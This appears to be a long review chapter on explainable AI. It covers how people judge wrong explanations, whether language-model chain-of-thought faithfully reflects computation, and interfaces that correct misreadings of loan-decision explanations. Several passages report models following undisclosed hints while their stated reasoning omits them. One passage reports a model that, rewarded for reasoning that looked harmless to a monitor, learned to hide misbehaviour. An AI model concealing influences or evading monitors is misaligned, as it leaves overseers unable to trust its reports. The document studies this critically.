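Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations have a misinformation effect, but the evidence for a lasting one is fairly weak. The gap between people given correct explanations and people given wrong ones was significant during the task. Afterwards it was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085), though the researchers count it as significant at 10%. People given wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who saw only the answers, but not significantly worse than people given correct explanations. Those given wrong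 explanations also classified more buildings correctly afterwards than people who had worked alone.

The comparison between the two groups with explanations is more relevant to detection. They trusted the AI almost equally, at 48.8% with correct explanations and 47.1% with wrong ones. Participants could open a description of the three styles at any time, so they had something to check the explanations against, which is unusual. But the AI's answers were always right, so anyone who simply copied them lost nothing by ignoring a bad explanation. The study also had no expert group.

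*Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) paired correct AI advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations. A person can in principle check the answer to a logic puzzle by reasoning, but the explanations influenced participants so much that they didn't verify the advice, and some misjudged answers that the AI had got right. The paper calls this the XAI halo effect. The result suggests that being able to check an answer isn't enough if the explanation discourages people from trying.

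### Where common sense helps

People do not believe every explanation they see. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results. In some, even incorrect explanations increased trust, but in others, nonsensical or very inaccurate ones reduced it. In the bird experiment, wrong photographs affected non-experts' reliance more than wrong descriptions did, perhaps because anyone can see that three pictures show the wrong bird. Professional knowledge also helps. The health-technology site DHInsights reports a study in which trained clinicians were much more resistant to an AI's explanations when these conflicted with their own clinical judgement.

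In each of these cases, people compared the explanation with what they knew or could see about the subject. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, and it can lead people to accept a wrong explanation or reject an accurate one. Suppose an X-ray system diagnoses disease partly from a watermark on the image, and its explanation accurately highlights the watermark. A radiologist will find this absurd and will be right to distrust the system. But if she decides that the explanation must be wrong, she will have dismissed an accurate report of a serious fault.

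Common sense is much less useful for spotting a wrong explanation when people have no expectation about what the explanation should look like. Most people can see that a bird isn't grey, but few know how much a third loan should matter to a credit score, or whether a long credit history should count for more than a low balance. When Kaur and colleagues shuffled the input names, even people with machine-learning experience voiced no more suspicion than usual. A rejected loan applicant can't check the prediction against the outcome either, because the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, call such tasks "hardly assessable" and are particularly concerned about misleading explanations in them.

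People may also notice bad outputs without help from an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people had some ability to tell when an AI's prediction was wrong, and that adding an explanation didn't significantly change this ability. So a user who rejects a bad decision hasn't necessarily recognized that its explanation was wrong.

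## Can people judge the reasoning that a language model shows?

A language model's chain of thought looks easier to check than a set of attributions because it is written in ordinary sentences. If the lender used such a model, the card applicant could follow a sentence like "five open loans is a lot" without training, and she could point out the mistake if she had closed three of them.

But suppose a clerk had typed "probably decline" at the top of her file. The model might have followed the note and given plausible reasons for refusing her without mentioning it. She could check every fact in the text and still not know whether the note decided the outcome. So a person who can find flaws in the stated reasoning may still be unable to tell whether the model used that reasoning.

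A model's answer can be right even when its written reasoning contains a mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm instead of 13, then adds up the sides using 13 and gets the right perimeter. A reader who spots the 16 has found a real mistake, but the final answer didn't depend on it.

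### Why written reasoning invites trust

People explain their thinking to one another in steps, so a text that begins "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like someone thinking. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this resemblance leads readers to treat the system as a mind, and so as something that could make a judgement for them. They don't think the resemblance alone is enough to make readers hand a judgement over. For example, people accept that strangers can think, but few would ask a random one to calculate a drug dose.

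Lack and colleagues argue that people defer when they also believe that the system knows better than they do. They trace that belief to the old reputation of machines as precise and objective, and to years of claims that AI outperforms doctors, most of which rested on weak studies. They cite an experiment in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They also warn that people may generalize from one success, for example by trusting a system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans to detect rarer diseases that nobody has tested it on.

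Many users never see the full chain of thought. They see a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". The summary might not be faithful even if the full chain of thought were.

Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons should be actively discouraged. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, and they describe some of the evidence for deference as anecdotal. They also don't discuss a drawback of their advice. Without the sentence about five open loans, the applicant might never learn that her file was out of date.

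### Finding a flaw in the stated reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. The researchers recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of thought about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had written the reasoning. After checking it for errors, the researchers left some of it unchanged and introduced one of three kinds of error into the rest. They removed a necessary step, made the text contradict itself, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

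Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, each from 1 to 7. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the benchmark that the situations came from. The table shows how many people reported an error.

| Planted error | Everyone | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
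| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label, even in reasoning that had none. When the verdict matched the label, they flagged contradictions 51 percentage points more often than error-free reasoning. When it didn't match, the gap was 55 points. For omissions, the gap was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 without. Disliking a verdict seems to have made people more likely to report an error, but not much better at finding one. The questions were moral ones, though, so someone who rejects a verdict can reasonably think that the argument for it is flawed.

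People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 from people who had seen error-free reasoning. Those who reported the error averaged only 1.99. All three averages are below the midpoint of the scale, although Park and colleagues warn of blind trust. Everyone in the study saw some reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether showing the verdict alone would have raised or lowered trust.

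The researchers also varied the tone. Some people read a hedged version with words like "might" and "perhaps", some read a neutral version, and the rest read a confident version with words like "definitely" and "it is evident that". The share who reported an error was 50.4% for the hedged version, 47.0% for the neutral one and 40.5% for the confident one. Agreement and trust barely changed. These averages are so low that they must include the error-free reasoning, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms, although the effect was largest for omissions. Morrison and colleagues found no significant effect of similar wording in their bird experiment, but they studied people's decisions about the birds, and the AI's explanations were much shorter.

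Omissions were the hardest error to spot, and they were also the most common when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the argument needs. Some omissions may be harmless, since people often leave out obvious steps.

The same six models had similar trouble when used as checkers. Asked the same general question as the participants, they caught between 30% and 68% of omissions. In a separate test, a model caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when also given definitions of the three types of error, with no increase in false alarms. Telling it to look for missing premises raised the figure to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the error-free texts. Nobody has yet tried giving the human participants these definitions.

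The researchers had edited the reasoning themselves, so even a participant who caught every error they planted would have learned nothing about how a model reached the verdict.

### Why the text may not describe the computation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an output unless someone has tested it. They don't expect it to record every calculation. It is faithful, on their definition, if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They break this down into four criteria, which the applicant's refusal can illustrate:

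- Each step must matter. If the model would still refuse her after "five open loans is a lot" became "five open loans is not many", that step was idle.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on something unstated, such as the clerk's note.
- The text must disclose every critical factor.
- The reasoning must be sound by the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

They are inconsistent about the last criterion, soundness. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. It is better to leave soundness out, because an applicant who wants to object to bad reasoning needs an accurate account of it.

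Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the change. Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations supported whichever answer they gave and did not mention the pattern.

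Other researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is also correct, so a reader could not have discovered by checking the arithmetic that the explanation differed from the computation.

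Barez and colleagues offer several reasons for such gaps. A language model performs many computations in parallel, but a text can present only one line of argument. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a derivation of the square root of 144 didn't stop the model from answering 12. Training can also widen the gap. When developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. Barez and colleagues concede that much of the evidence about internal computation comes from smaller models and may not fully apply to larger ones.

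Researchers themselves often take a model's stated reasoning at face value. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 21.7% as relying on the reasoning being faithful for their method or safety case, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger version of the prompt experiments, with 9,154 trials on 11 models that were current in December 2025. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, most of which contained a hint toward a wrong option. For example, the hint might be that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. This resembles the clerk's note in the applicant's file.

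Under ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate only to 21.8%, not a significant difference. The rate varied from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, although Qwen3-235B completed only 57 trials in the main experiment.

The reasoning was not necessarily unfaithful in the other 79% of trials, because it could leave out the clerk's note and still be accurate if the note had no effect on the model. By Mehta's counts, the model didn't mention the hint in 3,008 of the 3,819 trials that had no explicit instruction to report hints. It gave the correct answer in 2,101 of these, a different wrong answer in 525 and the hinted answer in 382. So the model followed a hint without mentioning it in at most 10% of the 3,819 trials, and in some of those it might have chosen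 that answer anyway.

The models mentioned the hint in the remaining 811 trials. Even if they had followed it in all of those, they would have failed to mention it in 32% of the cases where they gave the hinted answer, which is still a serious problem for anyone trying to detect hidden influences.

The rate at which the same model mentions a hint also varies between tests. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 32% of Mehta's ordinary trials, and in 39% and 59% of cases in two earlier experiments that Barez and colleagues cite. The rate depends on the hints and on which cases the researchers count, so it isn't a fixed measure of how faithful a model is.

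After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints. In the ordinary trials it said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as proof that the model deliberately avoided mentioning the hints, but the evidence doesn't support that. The question was leading, as Mehta partly acknowledges, and the hint was presumably still in the conversation, where the model could reread it. The model's yes is also more text from the same model, so it may not describe what happened earlier either.

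Models told in advance to look for hints and report them mentioned one in every trial of the main experiment, but also in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Both figures are doubtful because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", so it would have counted "I notice no hints". With the instruction, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers matching the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. These results depend less on the software. Drawing a model's attention to a misleading hint may make the model more likely to follow it, although the questions weren't matched between the two conditions.

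### The sentence-deletion test

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain of thought a model used. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 grade-school maths problems. They then chose a target sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output so that any change had to come from the deletion.

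Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant it hadn't. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. They saw the problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence and four marked sentences, and had to choose the one whose removal would change the target. As a clue, they saw how the replacement sentence began. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with AI reasoning and extra time made no significant difference.

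However, the participants weren't guessing at random, because at least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions. That shared answer was correct 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its introduction and results. The right figure must be 40%, or ten questions, because 42% of 25 isn't a whole number. People averaged 20.9% on Qwen-3's reasoning, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's. They evidently had a common idea of which sentences mattered, and it often led them to choose the wrong one.

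In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Its reasoning first restates these facts and then says, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably choose the sentence that restates the distance, but the correct answer is the filler about breaking the problem down. This is probably because the problem also gives the distance, so the model could still find it after the restatement was deleted. In another question, the correct answer was the opening "Okay, let's see", whose removal changed a sentence 17 places later.

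A reader who chose the sentence about the 60 metres would have failed this question despite understanding the argument perfectly, because that sentence supports the target and the filler supports nothing. The test measures only knowledge of how the model produced the text, not understanding of the argument. The study didn't ask participants whether the reasoning was valid or what the answer should be. They would probably have answered those questions well, since the researchers chose problems that educated adults find easy. The evidence shows that people can't work out from an argument which of its sentences influenced the model's next one. This is a narrower failure than Levy and colleagues describe when they write that "humans systematically misinterpret reasoning texts".

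Careful reading could have helped people answer some of the questions. In a problem about sheep, most people chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, although the text repeated that fact just before the target. The right answer was the sentence saying that Seattle has 20 sheep. People may sometimes have chosen wrongly because they overlooked repetition, and a little training might help them notice it.

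Deletion is also an imperfect measure of the mechanism. If the model can reach the target sentence by another route, removing a sentence it normally uses may change nothing. Barez and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that the text left after a deletion may be unlike anything the model would normally write, and this alone may change its output. The test also measures the effect on the next sentence, not on the final answer. Without the filler, the model might have worked through James's sprints in a different order and reached the same total. A change of wording matters to the card applicant only if the decision changes too.

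### Reasoning as partial evidence

Barez and colleagues recommend testing a chain of thought before relying on it as an explanation, but they would keep using it for communication and monitoring. The best argument for continuing to use it is that models can't complete some hard tasks without writing down intermediate results. On those tasks the text is part of the computation, so it may be more faithful on hard problems than on easy ones like those in the deletion test. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other domains, but they haven't tested any.

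When writing out its reasoning helps a model, the content may not be why. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing rows of meaningless dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones. The extra text may help simply because it lets the model do more computation.

A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is too incomplete to explain a decision. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, its developers have good reason to investigate, whatever else it leaves out. Similarly, if the chain of thought cites the clerk's note as a reason to refuse the applicant, she has grounds to ask about it. A mention alone is weak evidence that the note affected the decision, because Mehta's models often mentioned a hint and then gave the correct answer. The lack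 of a mention is even weaker evidence, so she can't conclude from it that the note played no part.

An unfaithful explanation can also help someone check an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the textbook argument to verify the diagnosis. But a good argument may also hide the copying, which could produce a wrong diagnosis for another patient.

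In the same way, the sentence about five open loans can alert the applicant to a mistake in her file, whether or not the model relied on it. To find out if the mistake changed the decision, the lender would have to correct the file and run the model again, probably several times, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

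## How can an interface correct a misreading?

In the nine interviews, people often kept their mistaken reading even after a dashboard and then a chatbot gave them the information their explanation had left out. Xuan and colleagues concluded that an interface should tell people why their inference fails before answering their question. They built a chatbot that does this, the Explanation Navigator, and tested it in an experiment with 316 people. Designers can also try to prevent the mistake by showing a second explanation from the start or training people beforehand.

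### The Explanation Navigator

The user sees one explanation, such as the card applicant's attributions, and types questions about it. Suppose she asks, "Would closing a loan raise my score?" The Navigator then takes four steps:

1. It works out what she wants to know, which is the effect of changing an input.
2. It compares this with the scope of the explanation on her screen, and finds that attributions can't answer her question.
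3. It tells her why they can't. The −12 compares her five loans with the average two, and doesn't show how she would score with four.
4. It shows her an explanation that does answer the question and tells her why it is suitable. Here that is the ICE curve for open loans, on which her score rises from 38 to 42 if she closes one.

If she had asked how much her loans counted against her, the Navigator would have answered from the attributions and skipped the last two steps. In the third step, which Xuan and colleagues call **scope disclosure**, the Navigator states only the limit that affects her question, because a full list would leave her to work out which limits mattered.

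The second step relies on a knowledge base that the designers prepare in advance. The entry for each method covers its purpose, its mechanism and assumptions, and its boundaries (the conclusions it can't support, including the misreadings found in the interviews). According to the ICE entry, for example, the method tests one input at a time and so can't rank the inputs by importance. Without these entries, the language model behind the chatbot would have to rely on its general knowledge of each method, which might not be enough because how widely an explanation applies also depends on the system (one applicant's curve applies to everyone only under some models). The designers therefore have to review the entries for each new system.

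The language model writes the replies and ordinary code computes the figures, as with the chatbot in the interviews. If the language model supplied the applicant's attributions itself, it might write −9 and −13 instead of −10 and −12, and she would find the wrong figures just as believable. Anyone with access to the lender's model can check figures that come from code.

The language model can still choose the wrong tool or misdescribe a correct result. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people asked the Navigator, and found that it had chosen a suitable tool for 83. They don't report how often it misdescribed a result. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar chatbot with a smaller language model, and found that its replies matched the computed result 93.6% of the time on one dataset and 91.5% on another. Even a reply that matches the result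 can mislead if the explanation method is unfaithful.

### The case for starting with the mistake

Xuan and colleagues based the last two steps partly on research into how people give up false beliefs. The studies they cite suggest that learning a correct fact doesn't erase an earlier misconception, and that people revise it more readily when they have both the old belief and the new one in mind. **Refutation texts** are teaching materials that use this principle by stating a common misconception, explaining why it is wrong and giving the correct account. For example, one might tell pupils that the Earth's distance from the Sun doesn't cause the seasons, then explain that the Earth's tilt does. According to Xuan and colleagues, these texts can change beliefs more effectively than giving the correct account alone or just telling people that they are wrong.

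The comparison with explanations isn't exact. If the applicant thinks that −12 means she has too few loans, she has misunderstood what attributions show. The third step already states and corrects that misunderstanding. The curve in the fourth step answers her original question about her score. So the research on refutation seems to support scope disclosure more directly than it supports adding another explanation.

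### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues recruited participants online, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. Each saw either attributions or ICE curves for two practice applicants. About a third had only a brief note on what the explanation shows. Another third also used a chatbot that took only the first three steps, and the rest used the full Navigator. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant.

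The researchers then removed the chatbots, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions answered correctly | Note only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
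| Attributions, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had only the note recognised out-of-scope questions about attributions no more often than chance (about 28%). Scope disclosure helped, and the full Navigator helped significantly more, but Navigator users still missed about a third of these questions for attributions and two-fifths for ICE curves. Both chatbots also improved accuracy on in-scope questions about attributions, so people hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

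The paper also reports overall accuracy, but two of the three overall figures for attribution don't match the results in the table. Weighted by the four within-scope and six out-of-scope questions, those results average 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%, while the paper reports 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0%. The Navigator's advantage over the note is about 27 points with either set of figures.

For ICE curves, the text gives only one within-scope result, the Navigator's 13.4-point gain over the note. Working back from the overall figures gives within-scope accuracies of roughly 76% for the note, 72% for scope disclosure and 89% for the Navigator. These fit the 13.4-point gain, but they also put the Navigator about 17 points ahead of scope disclosure. The paper describes that difference as not significant and the smaller 13.4-point gain as significant, which is hard to explain when the groups are almost equal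 in size. The separate results are therefore safer to use than the overall figures.

The most informative comparison is between the two chatbots. Their users had the same instructions and took similar amounts of time, averaging 15.7 and 16.2 minutes for the whole study, so the extra explanation probably caused the extra improvement. The comparison with the note is less clear, because that group averaged only 10.1 minutes. The researchers also gave only the chatbot users instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, along with suggested questions. One was whether a higher on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score, the same kind of question as some in the test. Some of the chatbots' advantage may have come from practicing such questions.

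The experiment did not test routing alone, in which a chatbot would move people to a better explanation without first saying what was wrong with their inference. It therefore shows that adding routing to scope disclosure helps, but not whether routing would work as well without the disclosure. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because routing alone had failed in the interviews. But the interviewees had already given an answer and defended it aloud before they used the chatbot. The online participants hadn't committed themselves to anything, so routing alone might have worked better for them.

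The participants also took no test before using the chatbots, so although fewer chatbot users misread the explanations in the final test, we can't tell whether any of them had given up a false belief. Participants took that test straight after the practice, so the effect may fade. Every applicant came from the same credit scenario, and few participants had any expertise. The test covered kinds of misreading that the interviews had revealed and that the knowledge base was written to address, so the Navigator may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

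Scope disclosure had one drawback. People who used the scope-disclosure chatbot rated the attributions as less detailed than the note-only group did, although the charts were the same. Users of the full Navigator rated them higher than the scope-disclosure group did. Apparently, telling people about a limit without offering an alternative can make an explanation seem worse.

In ordinary use, the Navigator can correct only the misreadings that appear in people's questions, and an applicant who is sure that a minus sign means "too low" has no reason to ask about it. In the experiment, the chatbots had many chances to correct misreadings because 77.5% of the questions were outside the explanation's scope, but participants were required to ask something.

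### Pairing explanations in advance

A designer can avoid relying on questions by pairing two explanations that fill each other's gaps. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues call these **complementary explanations** in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). One pair they recommend is a counterfactual with feature attributions.

One counterfactual is that the card applicant would have scored 50 with a payment rate of 84%. Attributions beside it could stop her from mostly blaming her late payments, because they show that her loans took off more points. The counterfactual shows that her payment rate needs to rise, which she can't tell from the −10 attribution. But neither explanation shows whether a sixth loan would help, so she could still misread even a recommended pair of explanations.

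The framework has four criteria for the second explanation. It should add new information, repeat little of the first, and share enough context for readers to connect the two. It can also work at a different level of detail, for example by showing what matters across all applicants. The last two criteria can conflict. The paper rejects pairing a counterfactual with a ranking of inputs for all applicants because readers may be unable to connect an individual case with the overall pattern.

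Xuan and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the second explanation adds:

information gain = information in the second explanation − information that both share

The paper suggests estimating the amount of information from features such as an explanation's length and number of inputs, but doesn't calculate it for any pair of explanations. The gain is greatest when the two explanations have nothing in common, which the paper considers undesirable. The formula also gives no extra weight to a new fact that prevents a likely misreading.

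The 2025 paper leaves a user study to future work. The closest evidence comes from the later interviews, where the dashboard included this pair but didn't reliably correct participants' misreadings. However, the participants had already studied each explanation alone. Seeing a well-chosen pair from the start might stop some misreadings from forming.

### Conversational systems

Most chatbots that explain AI systems answer each question without checking how the user understood the previous answer. An influential early example was TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). The system translates each question into a small programming language, runs the resulting commands and puts the results into prewritten templates, so that a language model can't invent parts of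 the reply.

TalkToModel computes several attributions unless the user asks for a particular method. To compare them, it slightly alters the inputs that each one ranks highest, and it normally shows the attribution for which these changes affect the prediction most. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but they may not learn that the explanations conflict.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, a chatbot, with a dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Participants answered questions about a model that predicted diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard, and chose "could not determine" for the rest. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8% right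 with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard, which works out to about 79% and 49% of all the questions.

This is good evidence that a chatbot makes information easier to find. But both systems contained the answer to every question, so "could not determine" was never the right choice. In the Navigator experiment, it was right for most questions. Someone could answer every question correctly in Slack and colleagues' test and still believe that a minus sign means an input is too low.

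Nguyen and colleagues replaced the part of TalkToModel that handles language with a newer language model and left the system's explanations unchanged. The original sometimes misunderstood follow-up questions, for example by mistaking what "it" referred to. Thirty people without special training used both versions, and their accuracy was 59.0% with the original and 92.1% with the new one. Again, all the questions were answerable and participants had the chatbot's help.

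*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports less encouraging results. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw no explanations, another saw them in a dashboard, and three got them through different chatbots. According to the abstract, conversation can improve understanding, but the results section reports no support for that hypothesis.

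People whose chatbot used a language model scored significantly worse than the dashboard group on the study's one objective measure of understanding, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study and the dashboard group spent 34. The measure compares the three inputs that a participant considered most important to their own decision with those that SHAP ranked highest for the AI, so someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score low. When participants had been right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, the language-model group kept their own answer 11% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the dashboard group and 57% for people without explanations.

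*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with written guidance. In this pilot study, 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals using a glass-box model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. While practising, some could ask a chatbot about the model's plots, and the others could read prepared answers to common questions. Both groups then took a test without this help. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the other group 47%. On questions about where the model went wrong, the chatbot group scored 34% and the other group 31%. Neither difference was significant.

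Many participants made little use of the help, and a study this small could have missed a moderate difference, although Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger study would change the result much. Their chatbot also wasn't designed to correct misreadings. Still, the study is a reason for caution about the Navigator, because the Navigator's comparison group had only a brief note. Its advantage might be smaller over a good page of written guidance.

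### Training before use

Everyone in Kruschel and colleagues' study took a short tutorial on reading the plots, so the results can't show whether it helped. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also had a tutorial, and most still accepted the flawed plots. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. But people who know when to doubt a system's advice may still misread its explanations. None of these experiments tested whether training helps people recognise questions that an explanation can't answer.

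The best evidence on correcting misreadings comes from the Navigator experiment. Because the researchers removed the chatbots before the test, the results show what people had learned from six or seven minutes of practice, not how well they would do with a chatbot's help. A lender could reasonably use the Navigator as a short lesson for loan officers, who read explanations every day. But a rejected applicant may receive only one letter and is unlikely to want a lesson before reading it.

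The lender could print a correction for her under the attributions, such as "A minus sign does not mean that you should increase this number." Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that listing everything an explanation leaves out is impractical, and that readers may not understand the list or know how to use it. A short list of common mistakes avoids much of that problem. The Navigator experiment tested only three kinds of out-of-scope question about attributions, and a few sentences could cover all of them. The experiment had no group that read such a list, so we don't know how much of the benefit requires a conversation.

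## What makes people check an explanation instead of accepting it?

The Navigator experiment required people to ask questions. At work, they decide for themselves whether to check an explanation, and checking takes time. Take a loan officer who receives the card system's refusals with their attributions. He gains by checking one when:

chance of an error × loss from missing it > effort of checking

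Suppose that 10% of loan refusals are based on a mistake in the file, and that a loan officer spends 20 minutes dealing with the applicant's complaint each time he misses one. Checking then saves him an average of 2 minutes per refusal, minus the time the check takes. Phoning another lender to confirm a loan takes 3 minutes, which is more than he saves. But if he can open the credit record from his screen and read it in 1 minute, checking saves him time overall.

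A more accurate system makes checking less worthwhile. If only 1% of refusals rest on a mistake, checking saves the officer 12 seconds on average, so even the one-minute check takes more time than it saves. Each remaining mistake still does as much harm as before. The officer may also count only his own loss and ignore the applicant's loss of a card, unless the lender gives him a reason to consider it.

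### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations had been too much work. In one of those experiments, people guessed the calories in a meal, and the explanation listed the AI's guess for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as guessing without it.

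The researchers used mazes so that they could vary the difficulty of both the task and the explanation. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

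In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone took the most work. It made no clear difference on the small ones, as the researchers had predicted, or on the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. Later studies changed other parts of the calculation:

- Some people got the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which is harder to check than a line. They over-relied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation.
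- A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of 1 cent.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each.

A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. It compares tasks like the maze to NP-complete problems, which can take a very long time to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Even the maze allows only a one-sided check, since a path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route fails but not that the exit is unreachable.

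Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They clearly did in five tasks, and in all five the explanation made the answer easier to verify. The explanation didn't do this in any of the other 24. In three of those 24, people and AI together also did better than either alone, but they did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which makes this evidence weaker.

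The same kind of explanation can help people verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some early praise, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, although they accept that faithfulness matters for finding faults in a model.

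The officer can't verify the refusal from the card applicant's attributions. The −12 describes how the system treated her five loans, but no explanation could confirm that she would have defaulted, because that depends on future events. He can, however, verify whether the five loans exist. In practice, the −12 helps him decide which part of the file to check first.

### Making people think first

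**Cognitive forcing** means designing a system to interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Forcing makes people put in some of the effort of checking, even though the explanation is no easier to check. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's with little extra effort.

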